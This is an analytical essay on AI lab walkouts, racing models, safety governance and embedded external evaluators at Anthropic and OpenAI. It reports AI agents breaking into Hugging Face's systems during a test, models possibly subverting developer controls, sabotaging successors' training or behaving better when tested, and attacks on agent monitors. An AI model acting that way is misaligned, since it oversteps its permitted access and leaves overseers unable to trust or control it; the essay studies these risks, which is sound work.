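In *Information in risky technology races*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that secrecy can also be dangerous, because a team may wrongly believe it is behind and start cutting corners. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the trade-off, in which teams compete less if they discover a wide gap between them and more if they discover they are close. Founders who have just left a lab know roughly how far behind it they are, but that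 knowledge goes out of date as both labs progress.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from the 2013 paper. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both firms race. If the risk is high enough, it no longer makes sense for both to race, and they can "pace", or go no faster than safety research. At risk levels in between, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

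One example falls in this middle range. A firm with a small lead would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, compared with 0.3448 if it raced immediately. That small difference is enough to keep the firm racing. If the two firms were level and each trusted the other to slow down, both would prefer pacing.

Hidden capabilities undermine that trust. If a firm can keep a new model secret until it goes on sale, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is moderate, pacing lasts only if this period of secrecy is short.

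The two conclusions differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so knowing more about rivals only helps the leader work out how careful it can be and still win. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep adjusting, so each can respond if the other speeds up. That seems closer to AI labs, which release models every few months and watch one another closely. Their result also gives critics of splitting another argument, because every new lab has internal models that the others cannot see. But Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms and do not show how much a third would worsen the problem.

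Labs do not always show more restraint when the danger is greater. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too, and if they cannot monitor each other well, each waits for the other to stop first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when players deploy, because all of them would suffer it. Whether a lab holds back depends largely on whether it thinks doing so would prevent a disaster or merely leave someone else to cause it, and the second belief becomes more reasonable with every lab that joins the race.

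### Why one split can lead to another

One extra lab might be tolerable, but the new lab can split too. *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2010) offers an explanation of why this happens, based partly on the histories of car, semiconductor and laser companies. Most of the companies it calls spinoffs were closer to walkouts, since their founders had often resigned after losing an argument about strategy.

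In the model, a firm does best when its strategy is close to a target that nobody can see. Its managers start with similar beliefs about where the target lies, then receive different evidence. The firm follows an average of their views, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager who disagrees with the result thinks the firm is worth less than it could be. She leaves as soon as this shortfall reaches the cost of founding a company.

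Suppose some dissenters at a lab value their own plan at 70 and the lab's plan at 50. The difference is 20, so they will leave only if founding a company costs less than that. At a cost of 25, they stay. If investors begin competing to fund well-known researchers and the cost falls to 15, they leave over a disagreement that has existed for years, even though nobody has changed their mind. Another group with a difference of 10 stays until the cost falls below 10. The ease with which neolabs raise money should therefore lead to more splits over smaller disagreements.

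Managers with more influence are less likely to leave. In the model, the shortfall is the square of the distance between the firm's strategy and the one the manager wants. Suppose a safety lead wants ten months of testing and her colleagues want none. If she has a fifth of the influence, the lab tests for two months, eight fewer than she wants, and the shortfall is 64. If she has half, the lab tests for five months and the shortfall is 25. If starting a company costs 30, she leaves in the first case and stays in the second. A lab that wants to keep its safety staff can therefore give them more say. Klepper and Thompson use the same reasoning to explain why departures become more common after an acquisition or a change of chief executive, when existing managers often lose influence.

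The founders of a new lab agree at first, since a shared view brought them together, but they too will receive new evidence and interpret it differently. Klepper and Thompson find that the chance of a split rises in a firm's early years and later falls, as managers learn what the right strategy is. They acknowledge that the later fall depends on the right strategy staying the same. At an AI lab, the right amount of caution probably changes with each generation of models, so the chance of a split may never fall in this way.

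Dissenters do not need a new idea to leave. Thompson and Chen note in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that many employees have left to continue working on an old technology their employer was abandoning. Safety staff who believe a lab has dropped its founding mission are in much the same position.

In the model, people leave a little too soon, because it leaves out the value of waiting to see whether a disagreement shrinks. It also leaves out competition between the new firm and its parent. Klepper and Thompson think such splits can be good for society, since managers often fail to recognise a colleague's good idea and a new company gives it a chance. That is easy to accept for lasers, but if the product might be dangerous, society has to weigh the benefit of a better idea against the risk of adding another company to the race.

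### Who stays behind

Critics of walkouts also worry about the effect on the old lab. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain are less cautious on average, as Hirschman's account of exit and voice would suggest.

Suppose ten people have an equal say in how long their lab tests a model. Eight want one month, one wants four and one wants eight. The lab follows the average, which is two months. Then the person who wanted eight leaves, and the average among the other nine falls to about 1.33 months.

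The person who wanted four months of testing was 2 months away from the lab's policy before her colleague left, and is now 2.67 months away. By Klepper and Thompson's measure, her shortfall has risen from 4 to about 7. If founding a company is worthwhile only when the shortfall exceeds 5, she had reason to stay before but now has reason to leave. Once she leaves, the lab tests for one month.

If the two who left start a lab together and again compromise on testing time, the new lab will test for six months. The average view among the ten people is the same as before, but the old lab's customers now get a model that has had half as much testing as before.

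The argument fails if the most worried people are not the ones who leave. If one of the eight who wanted a month of testing had gone elsewhere for better pay, the average would have risen slightly, to 2.11 months. It also fails if the lab replaces its critics with equally cautious people. If the chief executive was ignoring the staff all along, their departure does not change the policy. A public resignation may also alarm managers enough that they give the remaining safety staff more of what they want.

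Coxon's and Benton's resignations fit the pattern, but they aren't evidence of what the people who stayed think. A letter that staff at several labs signed in the summer of 2026 is a more useful source on their views.

### Could rival labs still coordinate?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the statement called for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. The signatories said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down on its own.

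Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI. By then OpenAI had lost Anthropic's founders and several later groups of safety staff, yet its research leaders still endorsed the same worry as the people who had left. This is evidence against the strongest version of the loss-of-critics argument, but it is weak evidence, because signing was easy and committed nobody to testing a model for longer.

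The signatories also disagreed about what to do. According to The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the arrangements themselves before the government stepped in.

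By mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the frontier was "sort of paused", though the labs had no formal agreement. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Business Standard reports that he had seen little sense in such proposals in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own. He now believed that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, if labs used the time to improve alignment.

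The four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called Amodei's essay a path forward. Amodei and Altman had been on opposite sides of the field's best-known walkout, so a split evidently does not prevent two labs from agreeing in public.

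It is much harder to find a limit on speed that the labs later accepted. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. In his model it would not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

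The labs kept launching products. In early October Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT and Google announced a new workplace agent, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. These launches show that the labs were still competing for the same customers. They do not prove that anyone broke a promise, because a lab can sell a cheaper model while holding back a more dangerous one. Altman had suggested that OpenAI might delay its stock-market listing to concentrate on safety. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November, at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

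There has been more progress on the promise of outside evaluators, because OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. An evaluator can give rivals some assurance about what a lab is doing, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests this would help. But by late November, the labs do not appear to have agreed on any binding limit on the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues describe growing fears that AI would soon be able to train its own successors, and new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs.

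Even the informal agreement has led to a lawsuit. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, plaintiffs in a federal court in California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of unlawfully agreeing to slow down, which would give paying subscribers less for their money. They cite the exchange of 12 September and trace the alleged coordination back to the July letter. Whatever the court decides, the case adds to the argument against splitting. When safety and commercial staff work for one company, its chief executive can order a delay without agreeing it with a competitor. If the safety staff leave to form a rival lab, the same delay at both labs may require an agreement between competitors, which is suspect under competition law.

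Fewer walkouts would not have solved the whole problem. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI would still have needed to reach an understanding with Google, Meta and xAI, and to worry about labs in China. It might also have lacked the rival chief executive whose essay started the September discussion. Anthropic has probably made a common limit harder to negotiate by adding another party with a lot to lose, but the others would have found it hard even without Anthropic.

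## The case for separating the checkers and keeping the builders together

A lab can separate the people who check its models from those who build them without creating another competitor. Supporters want most safety researchers to keep working with the people who train the models, since much of safety research consists of changing how models are trained. They object to a lab judging its own models and argue that the job should go to people who gain nothing from a launch, whether they work in a protected office inside the company or for an outside organisation.

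A lab's judgement can go wrong even if everyone there is honest. Suppose two more months of testing would cost the lab $200 million in sales. The testers see a 5% chance that the model will cause $10 billion of damage, which the extra testing would prevent. The expected damage is $500 million, so the delay is worth its cost. But if the lab would have to pay for only a tenth of any damage, launching now costs it an expected $50 million and waiting costs it $200 million, so it launches. It also has a reason to listen to testers who give a lower estimate of the risk, such as 1%.

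A checker with no stake in sales has no reason to distort the 5% figure. She may have too little reason to approve anything, though, because people will blame her for a disaster but won't thank her for a prompt launch. This is an argument for making risk assessment independent and leaving the decision to someone who must also weigh the downsides of delay. How well this works depends on how much weight the decision-maker has to give the assessment.

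### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett suggested that AI companies do the same. The first line is the researchers and product teams, who create the risks and must manage them day to day. The second is risk specialists, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

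For the model whose testers want two more months, first-line staff run the tests and try to fix the strange behaviour. A risk officer in the second line compares the results with the lab's safety policy and objects if the model falls short. The chief executive can launch over her objection if she can only advise, but if a release needs her signature, he has to persuade her or ask the board to overrule her.

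The internal auditors have no vote on the launch. They check whether the team ran the tests the policy requires, whether anyone left awkward results out of the report, and how often managers overrule the risk officer. They take their findings to the board, because auditors who reported to the chief executive would have to criticise the person who sets their pay.

Schuett made the case for this third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). He thought auditors could correct a board's mistaken picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He also warned that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that audits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice.

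Internal checkers have one large advantage over outsiders because a company has less reason to keep secrets from its own staff. Their weakness is that management can reorganise them. OpenAI, for example, needed nobody else's consent to move its safety teams under research in July 2026.

### What the labs had promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this the companies had adopted on paper. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks, after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a decent description with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may" scored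 lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The scores for independent checking were very uneven:

| Company | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
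| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

Anthropic came closest to having a risk officer who can stop a release. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and shares the final say with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belonged to the first line of defence or the second. The difference matters because someone who approves a launch shares responsibility for it and is badly placed to criticise it afterwards.

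OpenAI had a strong advisory group that reviewed test results and recommended what to do next, but the company's leaders could decide without it. The board had a safety committee and could reverse management's decisions. However, OpenAI's framework did not mention internal audit, so the board had no auditors of its own to tell it when to reverse a decision.

The most encouraging result is that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies mainly need to adopt governance practices that already exist, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and auditors. Measuring a frontier model's risks is harder because the methods may not exist yet, and a company that copied the best existing practice in that area would score only 39%.

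These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. SaferAI, which produced the study, had also helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. The scores predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let external evaluators report their findings without interference.

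### METR and the move outside

METR is the best-known attempt to put the checking in a separate organisation. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. In September 2023 the team announced that it would become independent, which METR described as the end of an incubation period, and in December it took its present name. Like the Safe AI Forum's parent, the Alignment Research Center did not sell AI models.

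METR is unusually well funded for an outside checker. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than nine times what AVERI had at its launch. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also worked with it on trial risk assessments and supplied access to models and tokens, the units in which labs measure model use.

METR at first mostly tested what models could do, but more recently it has also reviewed the labs' own arguments. Anthropic writes a report explaining why it thinks the risk from its models is low, and METR examines whether the evidence supports that conclusion. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for a report the following February, METR saw five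 passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In March 2026 a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

Governments employ outside checkers too. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before joining the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave two main reasons. First, he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He believed most people at the labs meant well, but the market constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. Second, he thought he could achieve more at the institute because so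 few senior researchers did technical work connected to policy, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed.

His third reason is that technical safety work in a lab speeds up AI progress as a whole as well as making models safer, which complicates the case for keeping safety researchers with the builders. Irving believed that the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but found this "uneasy to live in day to day". He thought it would be bad if all technical safety researchers followed him into work close to policy. He was arguing for moving some people from the labs to the checkers, which is a much smaller change than splitting the labs.

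### From testing models to working inside labs

Until recently, outside evaluators typically received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model can do serious harm while only the lab's own staff are using it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot learn about by questioning the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

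Apollo's main example was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The first step in Amodei's September essay on pacing was to embed evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab, and Altman promised to match it. Six days later more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep editorial control and to disclose how much access they were given. They also said no lab should own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.

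Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, appears to fail the condition about other business. The two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation contract if it embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

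#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company. They have company laptops, desks and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's internal design. METR may tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. A year earlier no lab had put a promise like this in its safety framework.

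Few evaluators have such terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report on 20 October and 5 November. METR's short summaries don't make clear whether the embedded team contributed to either review, so it is too early to tell how much the new access reveals.

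#### The pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its first trial of embedding outsiders, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour, and found new vulnerabilities. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

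The agreements that followed on 16 November cover narrower questions than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

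Apollo can question only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest others. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not know what it was.

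The other three agreements differ considerably. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that METR wanted to survey misalignment broadly but received access to a single large training run, within which it can choose what to investigate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi thinks looks much like contract work.

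Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three-lines model assigns that job to an internal auditor, which OpenAI's framework also lacked. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

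### The limits of an outside checker

Because METR is funded by donations, it does not need labs' fees, but it still needs a lab's permission to test an unreleased model. An evaluator in that position has some reason to avoid offending the lab, and the lab has some reason to invite whichever evaluator asks for the least. METR's narrow assignment at OpenAI suggests that this dependence constrains even a well-funded evaluator with a strong reputation.

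Publishing the terms helps because outsiders can then compare what each lab allows evaluators to do. Once Anthropic had let METR publish without approval, people could ask why OpenAI offered less. This is a small example of the race to the top that Amodei described, though OpenAI has so far only partly matched Anthropic's terms. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better, because a lab could not withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

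Secrecy about architecture is harder to deal with. Anthropic withholds architectural details because they might leak, which is a reasonable worry. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But architecture also affects whether anyone can supervise a model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of deception. Three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October had warned that new designs might reduce this written reasoning. If a lab adopted such a design, an evaluator who could not see the architecture might find out only after the model had become harder to monitor.

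The agreements also leave the launch decision with the lab. Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. An evaluator who discovers the 5% risk in the earlier example can publish the finding, but the lab still loses $200 million by delaying the launch.

Publication can still have considerable effects. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident shocked Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later. California law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own safety framework, so an evaluator's findings might become evidence against a lab. But $1 million is very little compared with $200 million, and the law gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

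A stronger arrangement would connect the external checkers to the internal ones. A lab could bar its risk officer from approving a release until the external evaluator had reported, and require her to send the board a written response to the report. This would combine the evaluator's independence with the officer's power to stop a launch. The labs already have most of these parts, though none of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined combined them all.

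#### The same small pool of people

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to check them have worked at the labs or alongside them. Irving came from two labs, and Christiano from OpenAI. People also move from outside checkers to labs. Of the researchers OpenAI fired, Mikita Balesni had earlier worked at Apollo and Tomek Korbak at the UK institute. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab next year may go easy on it, and one who has just left may defend former colleagues or act on a grudge. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should reduce these biases.

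They do less about shared blind spots. Suppose two evaluators each miss a dangerous behaviour 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a method they learned in the same place, that rises to about 11%. A lab that hired the second evaluator to cut the chance of a miss from 20% to 4% would get little more than half the improvement it expected. The signatories of the September letter therefore asked labs to use several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements.

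There are also very few evaluators for the amount they have to examine. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks, but Krell points out that bank examiners work in whole teams and draw on decades of established practice. Six people could investigate one serious question thoroughly, but they could not assure the public that there was nothing else to find.

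Hiring more evaluators would draw more cautious people out of the labs. Critics see the same drawback in walkouts, and it could be worse here if the checkers recruit the staff most willing to object. But an embedded evaluator works inside the lab, can encourage employees who share her concerns, and does not bring another model to market. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, so outside checking would have to grow a great deal before it emptied the internal teams.

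### Two earlier separations

The US Atomic Energy Commission once had the conflict of interest that critics see in AI labs. From 1954 it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and by the early 1970s critics argued that its promotion of reactors was weakening its safety rules. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency. Congress could do this without bargaining because both halves belonged to the government. It also gave the regulator the power to refuse a licence or shut a plant, and METR has no comparable power over AI labs.

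Independence took longer to achieve in practice. The new regulator inherited the old one's regulatory staff, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced its work. Supporters of nuclear power later made the opposite complaint, that the regulator had too little reason to approve anything. In 2024 Congress told it to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

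The accounting firm EY tried and failed to separate its auditors from its consultants. Independence rules prevent it from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies it audits. In 2022 its leaders proposed keeping the auditors in a partnership and turning most of the consulting business into a listed company, which could then sell to those clients. EY dropped the plan in April 2023, after the leaders of its US firm, the largest in the network, declined to go ahead.

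Much of the argument was about tax specialists. Auditors need them to check complicated accounts, but the specialists also earn good money by advising clients, so both halves of the firm wanted them. Audit partners had reason to fear that without enough specialists they would own a smaller and weaker firm. The split would not have made the auditors fully independent, since the companies they audited would still have paid them, as Anthropic pays Accenture.

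A lab that tried to spin off its safety staff would have a similar quarrel over the researchers who make models both safer and easier to sell. The new organisation would need them, and the lab would want to keep them. Embedding outsiders avoids the quarrel because the lab keeps its staff, models and revenue. That may be why two labs agreed to it within weeks, while none appears to have offered its safety team independence.

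## Does a walkout end the disagreement? OpenAI after Anthropic's founders left

### Why the founders left

In public, OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic parted on good terms. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably involve less product development and more research. Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come", according to a forum post of the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. The announcement did not mention any dispute about safety.

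According to The Decoder, Amodei says he left OpenAI because he no longer believed its leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the work on GPT-3, but people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. If that is accurate, even OpenAI's vice-president of research could not get the safety policy he wanted by arguing for it.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a longer account, which To Vima (2026) republished. It includes safety among the reasons for the departure, but most of it is about authority, credit and broken trust.

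Much of the trouble involved Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now its president. In 2017 Elon Musk, then the lab's main backer, had Brockman and Sutskever list what each employee had contributed. OpenAI dismissed 10% to 20% of its roughly 60 staff, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. Later that year Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei considered the idea close to treason.

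When Altman took over leadership in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him as leader if he did a bad job. The two promises are not strictly contradictory, but Amodei felt they conflicted.

The next dispute was over language models. Brockman wanted to work on them, and Amodei, who ran research, wanted to keep him out. Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-led the project, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman, and Altman reluctantly kept Brockman off the project. Amodei also felt he got too little recognition. He was angry, for example, to learn that Altman and Brockman had not told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. In 2019 Altman promoted Amodei and promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever.

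A few months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he meant. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him.

Near the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. OpenAI could have met the first demand by changing its reporting lines, without anyone leaving, but the second was about Brockman himself.

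In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei also wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which research and address the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, which fits his denial that a dislike of commercial work made him leave.

The Journal based its account on anonymous interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Altman's email about the promotion and Amodei's memo are documents that someone could check. The accounts of the private promises and the shouting match depend on the memories of people who may, in some cases, own shares in one of the two competing companies. OpenAI has said little publicly about the quarrel. According to the Journal, Brockman traces the difference to a 2016 conversation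 in which he wanted to tell the public what was coming and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. In his version, the two sides disagreed more about openness than about caution.

The personal and principled explanations are compatible. Someone who believes his chief executive makes conflicting promises about who is in charge has little reason to rely on a promise about safety. But having both motives makes the case harder to learn from, because a lab with the same safety policy and different executives might not have split.

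### Who actually left

In August 2022, an OpenAI insider disputed the common description of Anthropic's founders as OpenAI's safety team. He counted seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team, which tried to make AI systems do what people intend, at the time the founders left. His count excluded the separate group that studied the inner workings of models. Four of the seven still worked at OpenAI when he wrote, and none worked at Anthropic.

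Others who knew the company replied that the count was accurate but misleading, because it gave a junior researcher the same weight as an executive. All three people who had run or supervised the alignment team left OpenAI. Paul Christiano had led the team, Daniela Amodei had overseen the safety and policy teams, and Dario Amodei had led safety research before his promotion. Both Amodeis went to Anthropic, as did Chris Olah, who led the group studying the inside of models, and Jack Clark, the policy director. One of the critics had relied partly on LinkedIn profiles and warned that they are a poor guide to how much someone contributed.

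Most of OpenAI's alignment team stayed when Amodei left, so the company still had people who could do alignment research. But the loss of senior staff was severe, and seniority matters more than headcount for whether the remaining researchers could influence a launch. Those who left with Amodei included engineers who had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI was selling.

OpenAI soon hired more people who worried about AI risk. Jan Leike came from DeepMind to lead alignment, and Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on policy and on forecasting the effects of AI. All three had left by the end of 2024, which suggests that the conflict was not only about the personalities involved in 2020.

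### November 2023: the staff against the board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI has since restructured, but at the time a nonprofit controlled its commercial business, and the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two were Altman and Brockman.

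The board's dismissal of Altman partly repeated the quarrel of 2020, but it was not simply a fight between safety and speed. In sworn testimony in 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the other directors accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other, a complaint the Amodeis would have recognised. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development.

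Within a few days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI lab and said it would have jobs for their colleagues. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

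The board lost even though it had the legal power to fire the chief executive. To see why, suppose the directors score each outcome from 0 to 100 by how well it serves the nonprofit's mission. Keeping Altman scores 50. Replacing him scores 70 if the staff stay but 10 if they leave, because the board would then control a nearly empty company while the same researchers built similar models at Microsoft, where the directors would have no say.

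Firing Altman then makes sense only if the directors think the staff are more than two-thirds likely to stay, because a two-thirds chance of 70 and a one-third chance of 10 average 50. Once nine in ten employees had signed the letter, the chance of their staying without Altman looked close to zero. Taking him back under new directors might score 40, since the board would lose its seats and some of its authority. That was worse than the 50 for never having fired him, but much better than the 10 for losing the staff.

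The threat was credible because staff could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology. Signing also became less risky as more colleagues did it. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. We therefore can't tell from the letter how many signatories thought Altman was right about safety, or had even considered the question.

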